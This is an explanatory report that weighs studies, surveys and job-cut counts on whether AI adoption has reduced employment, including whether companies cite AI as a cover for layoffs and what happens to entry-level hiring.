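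The definition of AI matters more for Adecco's claim. Big data analytics is older than ChatGPT, and a supermarket chain that forecasts its milk sales from past receipts could plausibly count as an AI adopter. A study that groups such analytics with chatbots and AI agents is weak evidence about the newer tools, which are the ones people expect to take jobs.

### Firms that adopted AI after ChatGPT

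Economists at the Danish central bank studied these newer adopters and got a less reassuring result. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' IT use with a register of every wage payment in Denmark, which let them identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and track their employment monthly. Because the adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations, the economists compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend, then checked whether adopters had fallen further below trend than non-adopters.

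The shortfall at firms that adopted AI was 6% after two years and 11% in late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time posts, which hired less but did not lay off more people. The shortfall was 25% in AI-exposed occupations and 7% in others. Wages did not change.

A firm with an 11% shortfall may still have grown. If a firm with 40 employees was on course to have 50 by late 2025, the shortfall would leave it with 44 or 45. Challenger's count of job cuts would not include the five or six jobs it didn't add.

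Firms that had been growing unusually fast would probably have slowed down anyway. If they were also quicker to try AI, the method would count part of an ordinary slowdown as an effect of AI. The large gap between exposed and other occupations makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but hiring for some exposed jobs has been weak for other reasons too. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, shows that monthly hiring at firms that never adopted Copilot fell by a third, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Some of these firms may have used other AI tools, but the decline began months before ChatGPT came out.

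The Danish result seems to conflict with an earlier study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). That study used Danish administrative records and found no significant effect on total employment, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a review by the French Treasury economists Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026). The two results can both be right, because Bonin and colleagues did not find an economy-wide effect either. The small adopters employ too few people to change the total. Employment has fallen in AI-exposed Danish industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to firms adopting AI. Their data also ran to late 2025, when the gap was almost twice as large as it had been after two years.

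The best evidence on listed companies comes from what their managers tell investors. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search 340,361 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives regularly discuss results, for signs that a company was really using AI. The freight company XPO's deployment of new AI models to route its trucks counted, but a remark that AI was "top of mind for everyone today" did not. They classed a company as an adopter once it had given such signs for two quarters in a row. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had never adopted AI.

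From the end of 2022, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at companies that adopted AI than at similar companies that did not. For a company with 10,000 employees, that means adding about 70 fewer people a year. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2025, the slowdown was clearest at mid-sized companies and not measurable at the largest.

Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to substitute for labour after ChatGPT, but their figures are only weak evidence for that timing. The estimated slowdown was 0.3 points before ChatGPT, with a standard error of 0.4, and 0.7 points afterwards, with a standard error of 0.3. Only the second estimate is statistically different from zero. But the difference between the two is less than half a point, well within the margin of error, so the slowdown may have been the same all along. Rice and Guerrini also warn that a company planning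 a restructuring might start talking about AI at the same time, which would make AI look like the cause of cuts the company had already decided on.

### Adopters that grew

Other studies find that firms using AI have grown. *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a study that tracked AI spending and workforce records at nearly 22,000 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that employment at the heaviest adopters rose by around 10% in the first two years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) examines headcounts at the largest US listed companies up to 2025 and finds no large-scale contraction. In the technology sector, the companies that used AI most were also much bigger, which the paper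 attributes to large companies already having the data, computing power and experience to adopt AI. Growing companies also buy more software, so these findings are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the BIS or Danish results.

Adopters can also grow by taking business from competitors, as Adecco hopes to, and total employment can then fall. If one of two translation agencies with 50 employees each adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins many of the other's clients, it might grow to 55 people while its rival shrinks to 40. The adopter would have 10% more staff, but the two agencies' combined employment would fall from 100 to 95. Chopard and colleagues mention such losses at competitors, and also an opposite effect, in which lower prices leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere and so create jobs in other industries. Comparing adopters with non-adopters doesn't properly measure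 either effect.

AI's effect on hiring also depends on why firms use it. Lebastard and Sondermann, writing on the European Central Bank's blog in March 2026, found that AI use and investment had a positive effect on hiring overall. But firms that used AI to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people. Only 15% of firms using AI gave this as a reason for using it, too few to cancel out the hiring at other firms.

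That balance could change if more firms used AI to save on labour. If 15% of the firms using AI were trying to do so and each of the other 85% added one job because of AI, the cost-cutters would have to eliminate almost six jobs each before total employment fell. If half were trying to save on labour, and each of the others still added one job, the total would fall once the cost-cutters eliminated more than one job each.

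Studies of existing firms may also miss new jobs, since some will be at companies that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation for a similar reason. In US Census data going back to 1978, each group of new firms keeps about 80% of the jobs it starts with, so jobs at start-ups last longer than one might expect. This gives Adecco some support against the Danish result, though it doesn't show how many such jobs AI will create.

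### What executives say about headcount

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest survey asking executives whether AI has changed their firms' headcount. Teams from institutions including the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 90% of the firms reported no change in headcount due to AI over the previous three years, according to AI News (2026).

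This is good evidence against large losses across many firms. It is less informative about the net effect, which depends on the remaining firms. If 92 of 100 firms with 100 employees each report no change and the other eight each cut ten jobs, employment falls by 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. If four of the eight each cut ten jobs and the other four each add ten, total employment doesn't change. If the eight are much larger than the rest, the loss could be several times bigger than 0.8%.

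As in the OECD's surveys of firms, slower hiring may go unreported. A manager at one of the small Danish firms that adopted AI could honestly have answered that it had changed nothing, even if the firm was hiring more slowly.

Chopard and colleagues compared five recent papers on AI and total employment, including this survey. Three found no effect, one found an effect between zero and slightly positive, and one, on the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2025, found a negative effect. The papers use different methods, and Chopard and colleagues warn that the period is short, but the overall results are close to what Adecco describes. The European Training Foundation similarly concluded in a literature review that AI's effect on total employment so far is close to zero, and said that "the jury is still out" on the eventual effect.

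### The mix of occupations

Adecco's second piece of research is the US analysis in which AI-exposed jobs kept a stable share of employment. The best match is a regular report by the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* covered the June 2026 edition, in which the Yale researchers found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Another candidate is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which also has a June 2026 edition, but its figures show employment falling among the youngest workers in exposed jobs, so it fits Adecco's word "stable" less well.

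The Yale researchers measure how much the mix of occupations has changed with a dissimilarity index. To calculate it, they take each occupation's share of all workers at two dates, add up the differences while ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by two:

D = ½ × Σ |share at the later date − share at the earlier date|

Suppose an economy has 100 workers: 30 clerks, 30 nurses and 40 drivers. A few years later it has 26 clerks, 32 nurses and 42 drivers. The differences are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The index is half of that, or 4%, which means four of the 100 workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

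The researchers track the index from the release of ChatGPT and compare it with its path after earlier technologies arrived, such as computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported that the first edition, from October 2025, found the mix changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI was in wide use. The June 2026 edition again found somewhat more change in the early months than with the older technologies, but no major break. An update of 14 October 2026 still showed no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

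Four editions, counting the update that Rogelberg (2026) described in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, have had the same basic result, which is decent evidence against a sudden upheaval. But the index doesn't show which occupations grew or shrank. It would also be 4% if the economy had gained four clerks and lost two nurses and two drivers. It also misses changes within an occupation, so it would stay the same if a country had as many programmers as before but hardly any under 25. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had dropped by about 11% since November 2022.

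The measure of AI exposure determines which jobs count as exposed, and it can change whether unemployment appears to have risen more among exposed workers. Chopard and colleagues cite an analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) that used five measures. With two of them, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among other workers. With the other three, there was no significant difference.

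US white-collar employment looks less stable than the Yale figures suggest. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that it has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar workers' share of employment has fallen by roughly one percentage point. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose researchers estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. They write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

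This doesn't directly contradict Yale's findings, because white-collar jobs and AI-exposed jobs overlap but aren't the same. It also isn't clear that AI caused the decline, which began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies can have reorganised their work around it. The researchers point to higher interest rates and to companies reversing their pandemic hiring spree. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate, which is doubtful now that the US labour force has stopped growing.

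Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared industries rather than firms or occupations. They found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States, but found no clear link between an industry's AI use and its employment. They don't claim that AI caused the productivity growth, but Adecco would expect faster productivity growth without a clear effect on employment.

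### How many firms use AI

Adecco gives two figures for the share of US firms that have "integrated AI into core workflows at scale": 18% and fewer than one in ten. They can't both be right, and Adecco names no source for either.

The 18% is most likely the share of firms that use AI at all. It is close to the 19.5% of US establishments that used AI in their business functions in June 2026, according to Census Bureau data that PureSource News took from Goldman Sachs. Adecco's figure for Europe, 20%, also matches the rate of AI adoption by EU firms in 2025 that Chopard and colleagues report without mentioning core workflows or scale. If so, "fewer than one in ten" is the better figure for deep integration, which the summary overstates by about a factor of two.

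The two definitions differ greatly. A dentist who has a chatbot write the practice newsletter uses AI in a business function. AI would be part of her core workflow only if it did something like read the X-rays or run the appointment book every day. Sparks, Meyer and colleagues surveyed US executives and describe adoption as widespread but shallow, which is consistent with a high figure for use and a low one for integration.

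Adoption rates vary with the definition of AI use. In the BIS study, whose definition includes big data analytics, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees and 24% of those with 10 to 49 were adopters. By Rice and Guerrini's measure, about 43% of listed US companies and about 86% of listed Chinese companies had become adopters by the end of 2025. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI in November 2025. Part of any increase between earlier and later results may come from the new wording.

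The share of firms that use AI can also be a poor guide to the share of workers at those firms. Suppose a town has ten firms with 500 employees each and 90 firms with ten each. If five of the large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, then 20% of firms use it, but those firms employ 2,650 of the town's 5,900 workers, or 45%. Since large firms do adopt AI more often, it has probably reached the workplaces of more workers than Adecco's percentages suggest. This slightly strengthens Adecco's claim, because employment has held up even though more jobs have been exposed to AI than "one in ten" implies.

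### The 1.9 million new jobs

Adecco cites 1.9 million new AI-related jobs from 2022 to 2025, but the title of its source, a World Economic Forum article based on LinkedIn data, gives the number as 1.3 million. The difference might come from a broader definition of "AI-related" or from the addition of a second category of jobs.

Both numbers are gross counts, which include jobs that appeared but leave out jobs that disappeared, so neither measures AI's effect on employment. If a bank hires 30 AI engineers and closes a call centre with 200 staff, the gross count is 30 new jobs, but the net change is a loss of 170. Another bank that hires 30 AI engineers and closes nothing has the same gross count and a net gain of 30.

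Some of the new jobs may also be existing jobs with new titles. If an employer changes a data scientist's title to "AI engineer" but her work stays much the same, a count based on job titles could still record a new AI job.

Even if all 1.9 million jobs were in OECD countries, they would make up only 0.3% of the labour force there. The figure shows that AI creates some work, which few people dispute.

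### Two readings of low adoption

High employment alongside low adoption could mean that AI destroys few jobs or that its effect has barely begun. National employment figures can't distinguish between these explanations because, leaving aside effects on other firms, the change in total employment is roughly the share of workers at firms that use AI multiplied by the average change in employment at those firms.

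Suppose firms that use AI seriously employ 20% of all workers. If AI has no effect on their headcount, total employment doesn't change. If it lowers their headcount by 3%, total employment falls by 0.6%, which a rise in the number of older people at work could easily hide. Now suppose adoption spreads to firms with 80% of workers. Total employment still doesn't change if AI has no effect on headcount, but it falls by 2.4%, or about 15 million jobs across the OECD, if AI lowers headcount at those firms by 3%.

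AI may already be having a small effect of this kind. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in April 2026 that AI was eliminating a net 16,000 or so US jobs a month, according to PureSource News. If so, that would be nearly 200,000 jobs a year, but each month's loss would be far too small to stand out in the payroll figures.

Choosing between the two readings requires evidence from firms that already use AI, and that evidence is mixed. The BIS study and most of the executives support the first reading. The Danish results support the second, particularly because the gap kept growing the longer firms had used AI. Chopard and colleagues say economists see no overall effect yet both because adoption is incomplete and because gains and losses offset each other.

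Multiplying the Danish shortfall by the number of firms that have yet to adopt AI would be misleading, because the gap came only from small firms and large ones employ many of the workers. The firms that adopted AI in 2023 were probably those with the most work it could do. A roofing company that starts using it in 2028 may find little to automate, although it will have better software than the Danish firms had. Most of the available studies measure AI's effect on employment up to 2025, with tools that developers have since improved, so they are a more reliable guide to the first three years after ChatGPT than to the decade in Adecco's scenarios.

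## Whether companies use AI as a cover for job cuts

Studies that compare AI adopters with other firms can't test Machuel's charge that some companies use AI as a cover for job cuts, because they measure changes in employment, not why managers cut jobs or what they said about it. The most quoted evidence on employers' reasons is the monthly count of announced cuts in publications such as Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). News stories often treat its AI figure as the number of jobs lost to AI, but it counts only announced cuts that employers attributed to AI.

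### How Challenger counts job cuts

The firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. Nobody independently measures what drove each cut, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

An announced cut is also only a plan. If an employer gives a range or spreads the cuts over several years, the count includes the announced figure straight away. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. A job due to disappear in 2029 can therefore appear in the count for November 2026, even if the company drops the plan in 2028.

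Challenger, Gray & Christmas notes in its *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) that employers expect some of the people in the count to leave willingly by accepting early retirement. CME Group warns that the count mixes layoffs with attrition (not replacing people who leave) and omits jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. The count is therefore too high in some respects and too low in others.

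In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), the totals for the 26 reasons add up to exactly the 529,914 cuts announced by then, so each cut is counted under only one reason. But companies often cut jobs for several reasons. If a retailer cuts 1,000 jobs and blames both weak sales and a new AI system, someone has to choose one reason or guess how to divide the 1,000 cuts between them.

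Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger, Gray & Christmas decides whether to attribute job cuts to AI. Visa linked a 7% reduction to a drive for efficiency and said that AI would change how its people work, so the firm classed the cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, adopted software from Datavant and then cut the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed patients' treatment. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, a claim hospital leaders called "misleading". Because Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using, Challenger put the 12 jobs in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

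The "possibly AI" category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12, all of them nurses, in the first eight months of 2026. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said companies had swung from "hedging" to "aggressively citing" AI. Some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts may therefore come from employers who now say "AI" where they used to say "technology". The 2026 figure through November is 2.6 times the 54,836 AI-attributed cuts of 2025, but only 1.9 times as high if all the "possibly AI" cuts of 2025 involved AI.

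### The 2026 figures

AI's share of announced cuts has swung widely during the year:

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| **First half** | **443,604** | **101,743** | **23%** |
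| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | about 4,000 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **January to November** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

Most of these numbers come from the firm's own reports, including Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The AI counts for March and April come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page with a running news feed, and CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). September's total comes from CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). The AI counts marked "about" are calculated from the published shares and running totals.

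The figure of 142,393 appears in news reports such as CEO Magazyn Polska's *Zwolnienia związane z AI. W USA zapowiedziano 75 tys. cięć* (2026) and 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), and it is consistent with Challenger, Gray & Christmas's own publications. By July, the firm had counted 184,538 AI-attributed cuts since 2023, 112,713 of them in 2026, which leaves 71,825 from earlier years. Adding 142,393 gives 214,218, the running total that 中财网 reported in December. The totals for all causes, 75,321 for November and 692,510 for the year so far, match the firm's November page.

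AI is unlikely to have taken more than thirty times as much work in May as in October. A few large announcements probably explain most of the difference. In the spring, many of these came from technology companies, which announced 38,242 cuts in May for all reasons. In November, insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and consumer goods makers announced 16,807. Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and that insurers and consumer goods makers were now citing it too, as part of long-term plans for how work gets done. This could mean that useful AI is reaching more industries, or that companies in more industries have learned that investors like to hear about it.

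AI is also no longer the leading reason employers give for job cuts, as it was when Machuel spoke. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that market and economic conditions had overtaken it by the end of October, with 130,531 cuts. They led again in November, when employers attributed a third of cuts to them.

Total cuts through November were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, mainly because the Trump administration was dismissing large numbers of federal staff in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) attributed 293,753 planned cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency in the first nine months of that year. Government cuts have since fallen by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the overall drop. Most of the rest comes from retail and warehousing, where announced cuts each fell by 77%.

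The drop in total announced cuts makes AI's share look larger. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 attributed to AI would have been 12% of the total instead of 21%. The number of cuts attributed to AI is therefore a better guide to change than their share, though it still depends on what employers choose to say.

### AI-attributed cuts compared with all layoffs

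The 142,393 cuts over eleven months average about 12,900 a month. From its monthly survey of employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that US layoffs and discharges were mostly between 1.6 and 1.9 million a month in 2025. Compared with 1.7 million, 12,900 is about 0.8%, and even the record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 would be 2.3%.

The two series measure different things, so these percentages aren't AI's share of layoffs. The government counts people who have lost their jobs at employers of every size, including a waiter whose restaurant closes, a builder whose project ends and a cashier fired for stealing. Challenger counts jobs that employers plan to cut, perhaps years later and perhaps without dismissing anyone.

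The cuts Challenger counted in 2026, for all reasons, average about 63,000 a month, less than 4% of official layoffs. Employers gave no public reason for most of the others, and AI could have played a part in some of them. But applying Challenger's 21% to all 1.7 million, which would give about 350,000 AI layoffs a month, would be wrong because the mix of industries differs. Technology companies account for about a quarter of the cuts Challenger counts, while restaurants and building sites, which AI affects much less, contribute heavily to ordinary turnover.

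Goldman Sachs keeps a similar count. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The bank also models AI's net effect on employment. By June it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, down from its April estimate of 16,000. The lower figure is close to Challenger's monthly average, but largely by coincidence, because the model includes people whom firms never hired, which Challenger's count leaves out.

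The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 are far too few to amount to an employment collapse. Even if every employer that named AI was telling the truth and carried out its whole plan at once, and nobody affected found other work, the cuts would leave fewer than one in a thousand American workers without a job.

### Five meanings of "because of AI"

An employer that says it is cutting jobs because of AI may mean that AI already does the work. If the nurses' union is right about Montefiore, AI software now reviews the treatment that 12 nurses used to review. In that case AI has displaced the nurses, and it would be accurate to give AI as the reason.

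More often, the company expects AI to do the work later. Procter & Gamble plans to reach its smaller workforce through automation by 2030, according to 中财网. If managers believe such a forecast, it isn't a cover, even if it turns out to be wrong. Their belief is easier to judge when the plan is specific. A company might say that it has 400 people scheduling deliveries, that software will take over the routine routes next year and that 150 people will handle the rest. If it says only that AI will make it leaner, it may have no plan for the work. Human Resources Director similarly argues that a plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting if the company can't name the work it is redesigning.

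The company may instead cut jobs because it needs the money for AI. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. A software firm could dismiss 200 testers to pay for its share of that and test less, even though no program can do their work. AI would be a real cause of the layoffs, but the firm would mislead people if it said AI had made the testers unnecessary. Some of the money creates jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

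A company can lose customers to AI and cut jobs as a result, whether or not it uses AI itself. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, cut 388 jobs in October 2025, about 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Naming AI wasn't a cover, because students who can get answers from a chatbot have less reason to pay Chegg.

Finally, a company may attribute job cuts to AI that it would have made without it, a practice known as AI washing. For example, a company that hired too many people in 2021 and whose sales have since fallen might explain its cuts to investors by saying it is becoming an "AI-first" business.

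One announcement can combine these causes. A company that cuts 1,000 jobs might eliminate 200 because software does the work, 300 to pay for data centres and 500 because sales have fallen. If it attributes all 1,000 to AI, the explanation is false for half of them. Machuel could fairly call that a cover, though a critic could still fairly attribute the other 500 cuts to AI.

### Microsoft, Amazon, HSBC and Standard Chartered

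Machuel named no companies, but Revill's story mentioned these four alongside his accusation.

The accusation does not fit Microsoft well, because its head of personnel had denied that AI was replacing the roles it cut. The company was not in financial trouble either, with a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. If it cut staff to help pay for data centres, as some suspect, it played down AI's role, which is the opposite of what Machuel described.

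Amazon has given several explanations for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to employees that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and its head of personnel wrote in a memo that AI was transformative and that Amazon needed fewer layers of management. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about money, and not about AI either, "not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, meaning that Amazon had added too many layers. The company's $21 billion profit that quarter supports his claim that the cuts were not really about money.

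The memo alone could have led readers to conclude that AI was behind the cuts, but Jassy corrected that impression in front of investors, whom a company using AI as a cover would want to impress. His correction makes deliberate AI washing unlikely in the October cuts, but it is weak evidence about the further 16,000 cuts that Amazon announced in January 2026.

HSBC had reasons to cut jobs before it made its current plans for AI. Its chief executive, Georges Elhedery, began reorganising the bank in October 2024. In February 2025 HSBC set a target of $1.5 billion in annual savings by the end of 2026, largely by removing duplicated roles and layers of management. The bank would have needed to cut jobs to meet this target even without AI. If it later presented those cuts as the result of AI, Machuel's charge would apply to HSBC. The target alone doesn't show that it did so, and AI could also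 justify cuts beyond the original plan.

Standard Chartered fits the accusation better than Microsoft or Amazon, because Winters did link job cuts to AI. But the bank had just had a record quarter, so he had no weak results to hide. Restructuring is a more plausible hidden motive, since large banks often try to reduce their back-office costs. Still, if the bank has automated away 25,000 roles under Winters, automation is a credible reason for cutting 8,000 more by 2030, though software much older than today's AI must have replaced many of the earlier roles. It was reasonable for the Hong Kong regulator to ask about a pretext, but its question doesn't establish that there was one.

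### Surveys and legal notices

Employers have less to gain from blaming layoffs on AI when they answer economists than when they address investors. In August 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in and around the city about AI. No more than about 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, and no manufacturers reported doing so. More firms said AI had led them to hire fewer people, and more expected AI-related layoffs in the following six months. These results support Machuel's view that replacement was rare, but the survey covered only one region and predates the surge in AI-attributed cuts that began in March 2026.

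Larger employers in New York State must give the state 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. An employer that ticks it must name the technology, such as AI or robots. In nearly a year, none of the companies that filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, ticked the box.

The share of job cuts attributed to AI varies greatly with who is asking. AI accounts for about a fifth of the cuts employers announce publicly, 1.4% of the answers Machuel cited from people in layoff plans, and none of the early notices in New York. This is roughly what one would expect if companies exaggerated AI's role to investors and were more careful on a government form.

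But an honest employer could produce the same pattern. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres, or because it expects to automate them in 2028, could tell investors that AI was a reason and still leave the box empty, because no machine has yet taken over the work. The timing also differs, since most of the early notices came before the large AI-attributed cuts of spring 2026. A company might also leave the box empty to avoid press coverage for being the first to tick it.

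Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was something like overhiring. One of its arguments was that productivity growth should be speeding up if AI were doing the work of the people who had left, and that in general it wasn't.

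The productivity argument works well against claims of mass replacement, but less well against the cuts that employers attribute to AI, which are too few to affect productivity noticeably. If AI took over the work of all 142,393 people and the economy produced as much as before, output per worker would rise by about 0.1%. Productivity ordinarily fluctuates by much more than that, so a normal productivity figure can't show that these cuts had other causes.

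Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that AI was not replacing workers "en masse" in the labour data. Employers could still be honest in attributing many job cuts to AI if most were cutting jobs in anticipation of AI's effects or to pay for equipment.

### Reasons to hide AI's role

Machuel is right that investors can reward companies for talking about AI. CBS News gives the example of Allbirds, whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced that it would move from footwear to AI.

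Andy Challenger said that blaming AI for layoffs can win over investors but drive away current and future employees. Winters had to apologise to his staff after speaking about them in terms that investors might have liked. A company that needs to recruit programmers, or that sells to the public, may decide it is safer to call its layoffs "restructuring".

Admitting that AI caused job cuts can also create obligations. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the nurses' grievance against Montefiore would require the hospital to meet union leaders under its new contract. A hospital in that position has a reason to say its software doesn't replace nurses, whether or not it does. Across health care, Challenger had by July recorded only 39 cuts that an employer attributed to AI, all at one Californian telehealth company. The true number may be close to that, since much of the work is hard to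 automate, but the lack of employer reports isn't good evidence for this.

Companies can also hide AI's role by hiring less, and Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's count of 208,000 leaves this out. Goldman has also compared industries without relying on employers' statements. Where more firms use AI, payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly and unemployment is higher, a relationship Goldman calls statistically significant. It sees the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Some of these industries also hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern suggests that AI is more than an excuse.

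Andy Challenger made a different objection in April, speaking about technology companies that were moving their spending from staff to AI. He said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is taking "the money for those roles". If he is right, Machuel could be correct that AI didn't take over the work but wrong to imply that it had little to do with the layoff.

The difference matters for Adecco's forecast because jobs cut to pay for AI should be more likely to return than jobs cut because AI does the work. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people to buy computing equipment. If spending on AI slows in 2028, the company may have money to hire again, and it still has work for them to do. If it dismissed them because software does their work, the slowdown gives it no reason to hire them back. A count that combines both cases doesn't show how many of the jobs might return.

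### Disclosure bills and proof in a single case

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many workers they had laid off or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had filled or left empty because of it. The department would publish the results. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

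Including unfilled jobs would improve on Challenger's count, which misses them. But the reports would depend on how the rules define "because of AI". A company that cut 500 jobs to pay for data centres, without replacing anyone with software, could truthfully report none if the rules covered only work that AI already does. It might have to report all 500 if they covered any layoff in which AI played a part. Separate questions about automation, expected automation and spending would be more useful than one question about AI.

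Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulations take shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. A legal duty to report would help only if someone could check the answers, for example against payroll records and what the company tells its investors.

Suppose an insurer dismisses 500 claims handlers in March and says that AI has made them unnecessary. An investigator could start by checking what share of claims software settled before the dismissals. If it settled 5% in February, and the remaining staff now work longer hours while customers wait longer, AI can't be doing most of the dismissed handlers' work. If it settled 60% and waiting times haven't changed, the insurer's explanation is probably true.

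She would also want to know what happened to the work. The insurer might have moved it to a contractor in another country, or stopped selling the policies that produced most of the claims. In either case, the handlers would have lost their jobs even without the software.

The best evidence would be the insurer's own papers from before the announcement. If they showed that the finance department chose the number 500 in November to meet a savings target, without estimating what software could do, and that the press office added the AI explanation in February, that would come close to proving a cover. If the November papers instead contained a trial of the software and an estimate of how many handlers it could replace, the charge would fail even if the estimate later proved too optimistic.

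Rehiring people doesn't prove that a company lied about why it cut jobs. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was recruiting people for customer service again because its chief executive thought quality had suffered. Klarna seems to have expected too much of its software rather than invented a reason for job cuts.

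## Entry-level jobs and the supply of experienced workers

According to Revill, Machuel conceded in July that some entry-level jobs were disappearing, and said that employers could not simply cut junior posts without damaging their future supply of skilled staff. If AI is the reason, it has already begun to reduce employment among entry-level workers. The damage to that supply would take longer to notice, because a firm that hires no beginners in 2026 may not run short of experienced people until the 2030s.

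### The payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They kept only firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided workers into six age groups, the youngest aged 22 to 25, and occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main measure of exposure uses ratings made with GPT-4 of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. A second measure uses people's requests to the chatbot Claude, and separates requests to carry out a task from requests for help with it.

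Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These figures support Adecco's claim, and the economists say they see no widespread displacement.

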